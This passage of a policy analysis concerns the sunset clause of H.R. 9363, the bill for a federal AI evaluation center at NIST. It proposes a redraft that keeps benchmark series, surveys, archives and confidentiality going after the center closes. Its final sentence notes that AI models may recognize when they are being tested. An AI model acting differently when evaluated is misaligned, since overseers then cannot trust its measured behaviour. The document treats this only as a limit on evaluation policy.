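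Each extra copy of a private test makes a leak more likely. Some tests of biological and cyber risks may be too sensitive to share, and a diplomatic dispute could end the arrangement. Congress also has no authority over AISI, which could drop an American series to save money. Partners could probably keep a benchmark series going for a few years, but they would have difficulty continuing a survey of Americans.

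### Cheap protections

A mandate should make overlap testing a legal duty. Before an evaluator replaces a test, a survey company or its agent software, it should run the old and new versions side by side. This adds roughly one round of testing, and a manager who is short of money may be tempted to skip it because the damage from skipping it appears only later.

A mandate can set aside money for winding down the evaluator. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) kept a small team until January 2026 to make final payments and settle music rights, according to its *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Addresses Operations Following Loss of Federal Funding* (2025). An evaluator would need a similar team to finish its last round of measurement and document its methods. Four specialists would cost about $764,000 for a year, and computing and storage might bring the total to $1 million. If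 Congress appropriated the full $20 million a year in H.R. 9363, setting aside 1% each year for five years would cover that total.

An AI evaluator should deposit its records in an outside archive every year, while the people who understand the data still work at the evaluator. MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) reports that CPB supported the American Archive of Public Broadcasting and arranged for the University of Maryland to preserve its records. The National Archives could store an evaluator's material but would not run the tests, so each deposit should include the software, prompts, scoring rules and notes on failed runs. Dangerous test questions would need classified storage.

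*Lasting confidentiality.* The law should keep protecting developers' information after the evaluator closes, but it should treat the evaluator's own scores separately. Otherwise, a permanent secrecy rule could keep the public from seeing the series of scores.

### Redrafting the sunset in H.R. 9363

The sunset in H.R. 9363 is a single sentence that ends the whole section after five years. A replacement could keep the fifth anniversary as the date of a serious review:

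1. **Review.** By the fifth anniversary, GAO publishes a review of the center's accuracy, independence, cost and progress on its long-term measurements. It also recommends whether the center should stay in NIST.
2. **Term.** The center and its special hiring power end on the seventh anniversary unless Congress extends them.
3. **Measurement.** NIST has a permanent duty to repeat a core set of tests and surveys at least once a year. It may sign agreements with developers for this purpose. Before changing a method, it runs the old and new versions together.
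4. **Records.** Each year, NIST deposits the tests, settings, transcripts, results and raw survey answers with the National Archives, under suitable security.
5. **Confidentiality.** The limits on disclosing and using developers' information continue after the center ends. They do not cover scores that NIST produces and that reveal no trade secret.
6. **Partners.** NIST may keep copies with allied evaluators and test models jointly with them, including after the center ends.
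7. **Closure.** NIST sets aside 1% of the center's yearly appropriation, available until spent, for a wind-down of up to 12 months.

If the president signed the bill on 31 March 2027, GAO's review would be due by 31 March 2032, the day the committee's text would end the center. Congress would then have two years to decide. The authorization of appropriations, which stops in fiscal 2032, would have to continue to 2034 for the center and indefinitely for the core measurements.

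| Event | Committee's text | Redraft | What the change protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress has not decided by March 2032 | The center ends | It has two more years | Staff and current projects |
| Congress never renews the center | The duty to measure ends too | NIST continues the core series | The benchmark series and long surveys |
| A test becomes saturated | The director decides how to replace it | NIST runs the old and new tests together | The link between their scores |
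| The staff who ran a survey leave | No special rule on their records | The archive has the methods and raw answers | A successor's ability to repeat the survey |
| A regulator asks for a developer's old file | The ban on regulatory use has ended | The ban still applies | Developers' willingness to share |
| The center closes | No money set aside | Up to a year to finish and hand over | The last round of measurements |

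The original bill makes a study of the center's location optional, so the first clause mainly moves that question into a compulsory review by someone outside the Commerce Department. The third clause matters most, because without it the redraft would only postpone the end of the measurements by two years.

The third clause makes only the measurement part of a temporary programme permanent. Opponents could fairly object to that, but Congress would still decide every year how much to spend on it.

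### Failures that no drafting prevents

A later Congress can repeal any of these clauses or refuse to fund them. It could also cancel the wind-down reserve, unless NIST had already committed the money. The redraft also would not stop a president from dismissing a director or withholding funds.

A legal duty also achieves little without the means to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about OpenAI's proposal for mandatory federal testing, which would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test. An underfunded NIST could likewise meet a duty to measure annually by running a few easy tests that reveal little.

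As long as testing is voluntary, developers can refuse access or retire an old model before the evaluator has linked it to a new test. A law also cannot stop models from recognizing tests or guarantee that surveys will still find a comparable group of people who do not use AI.
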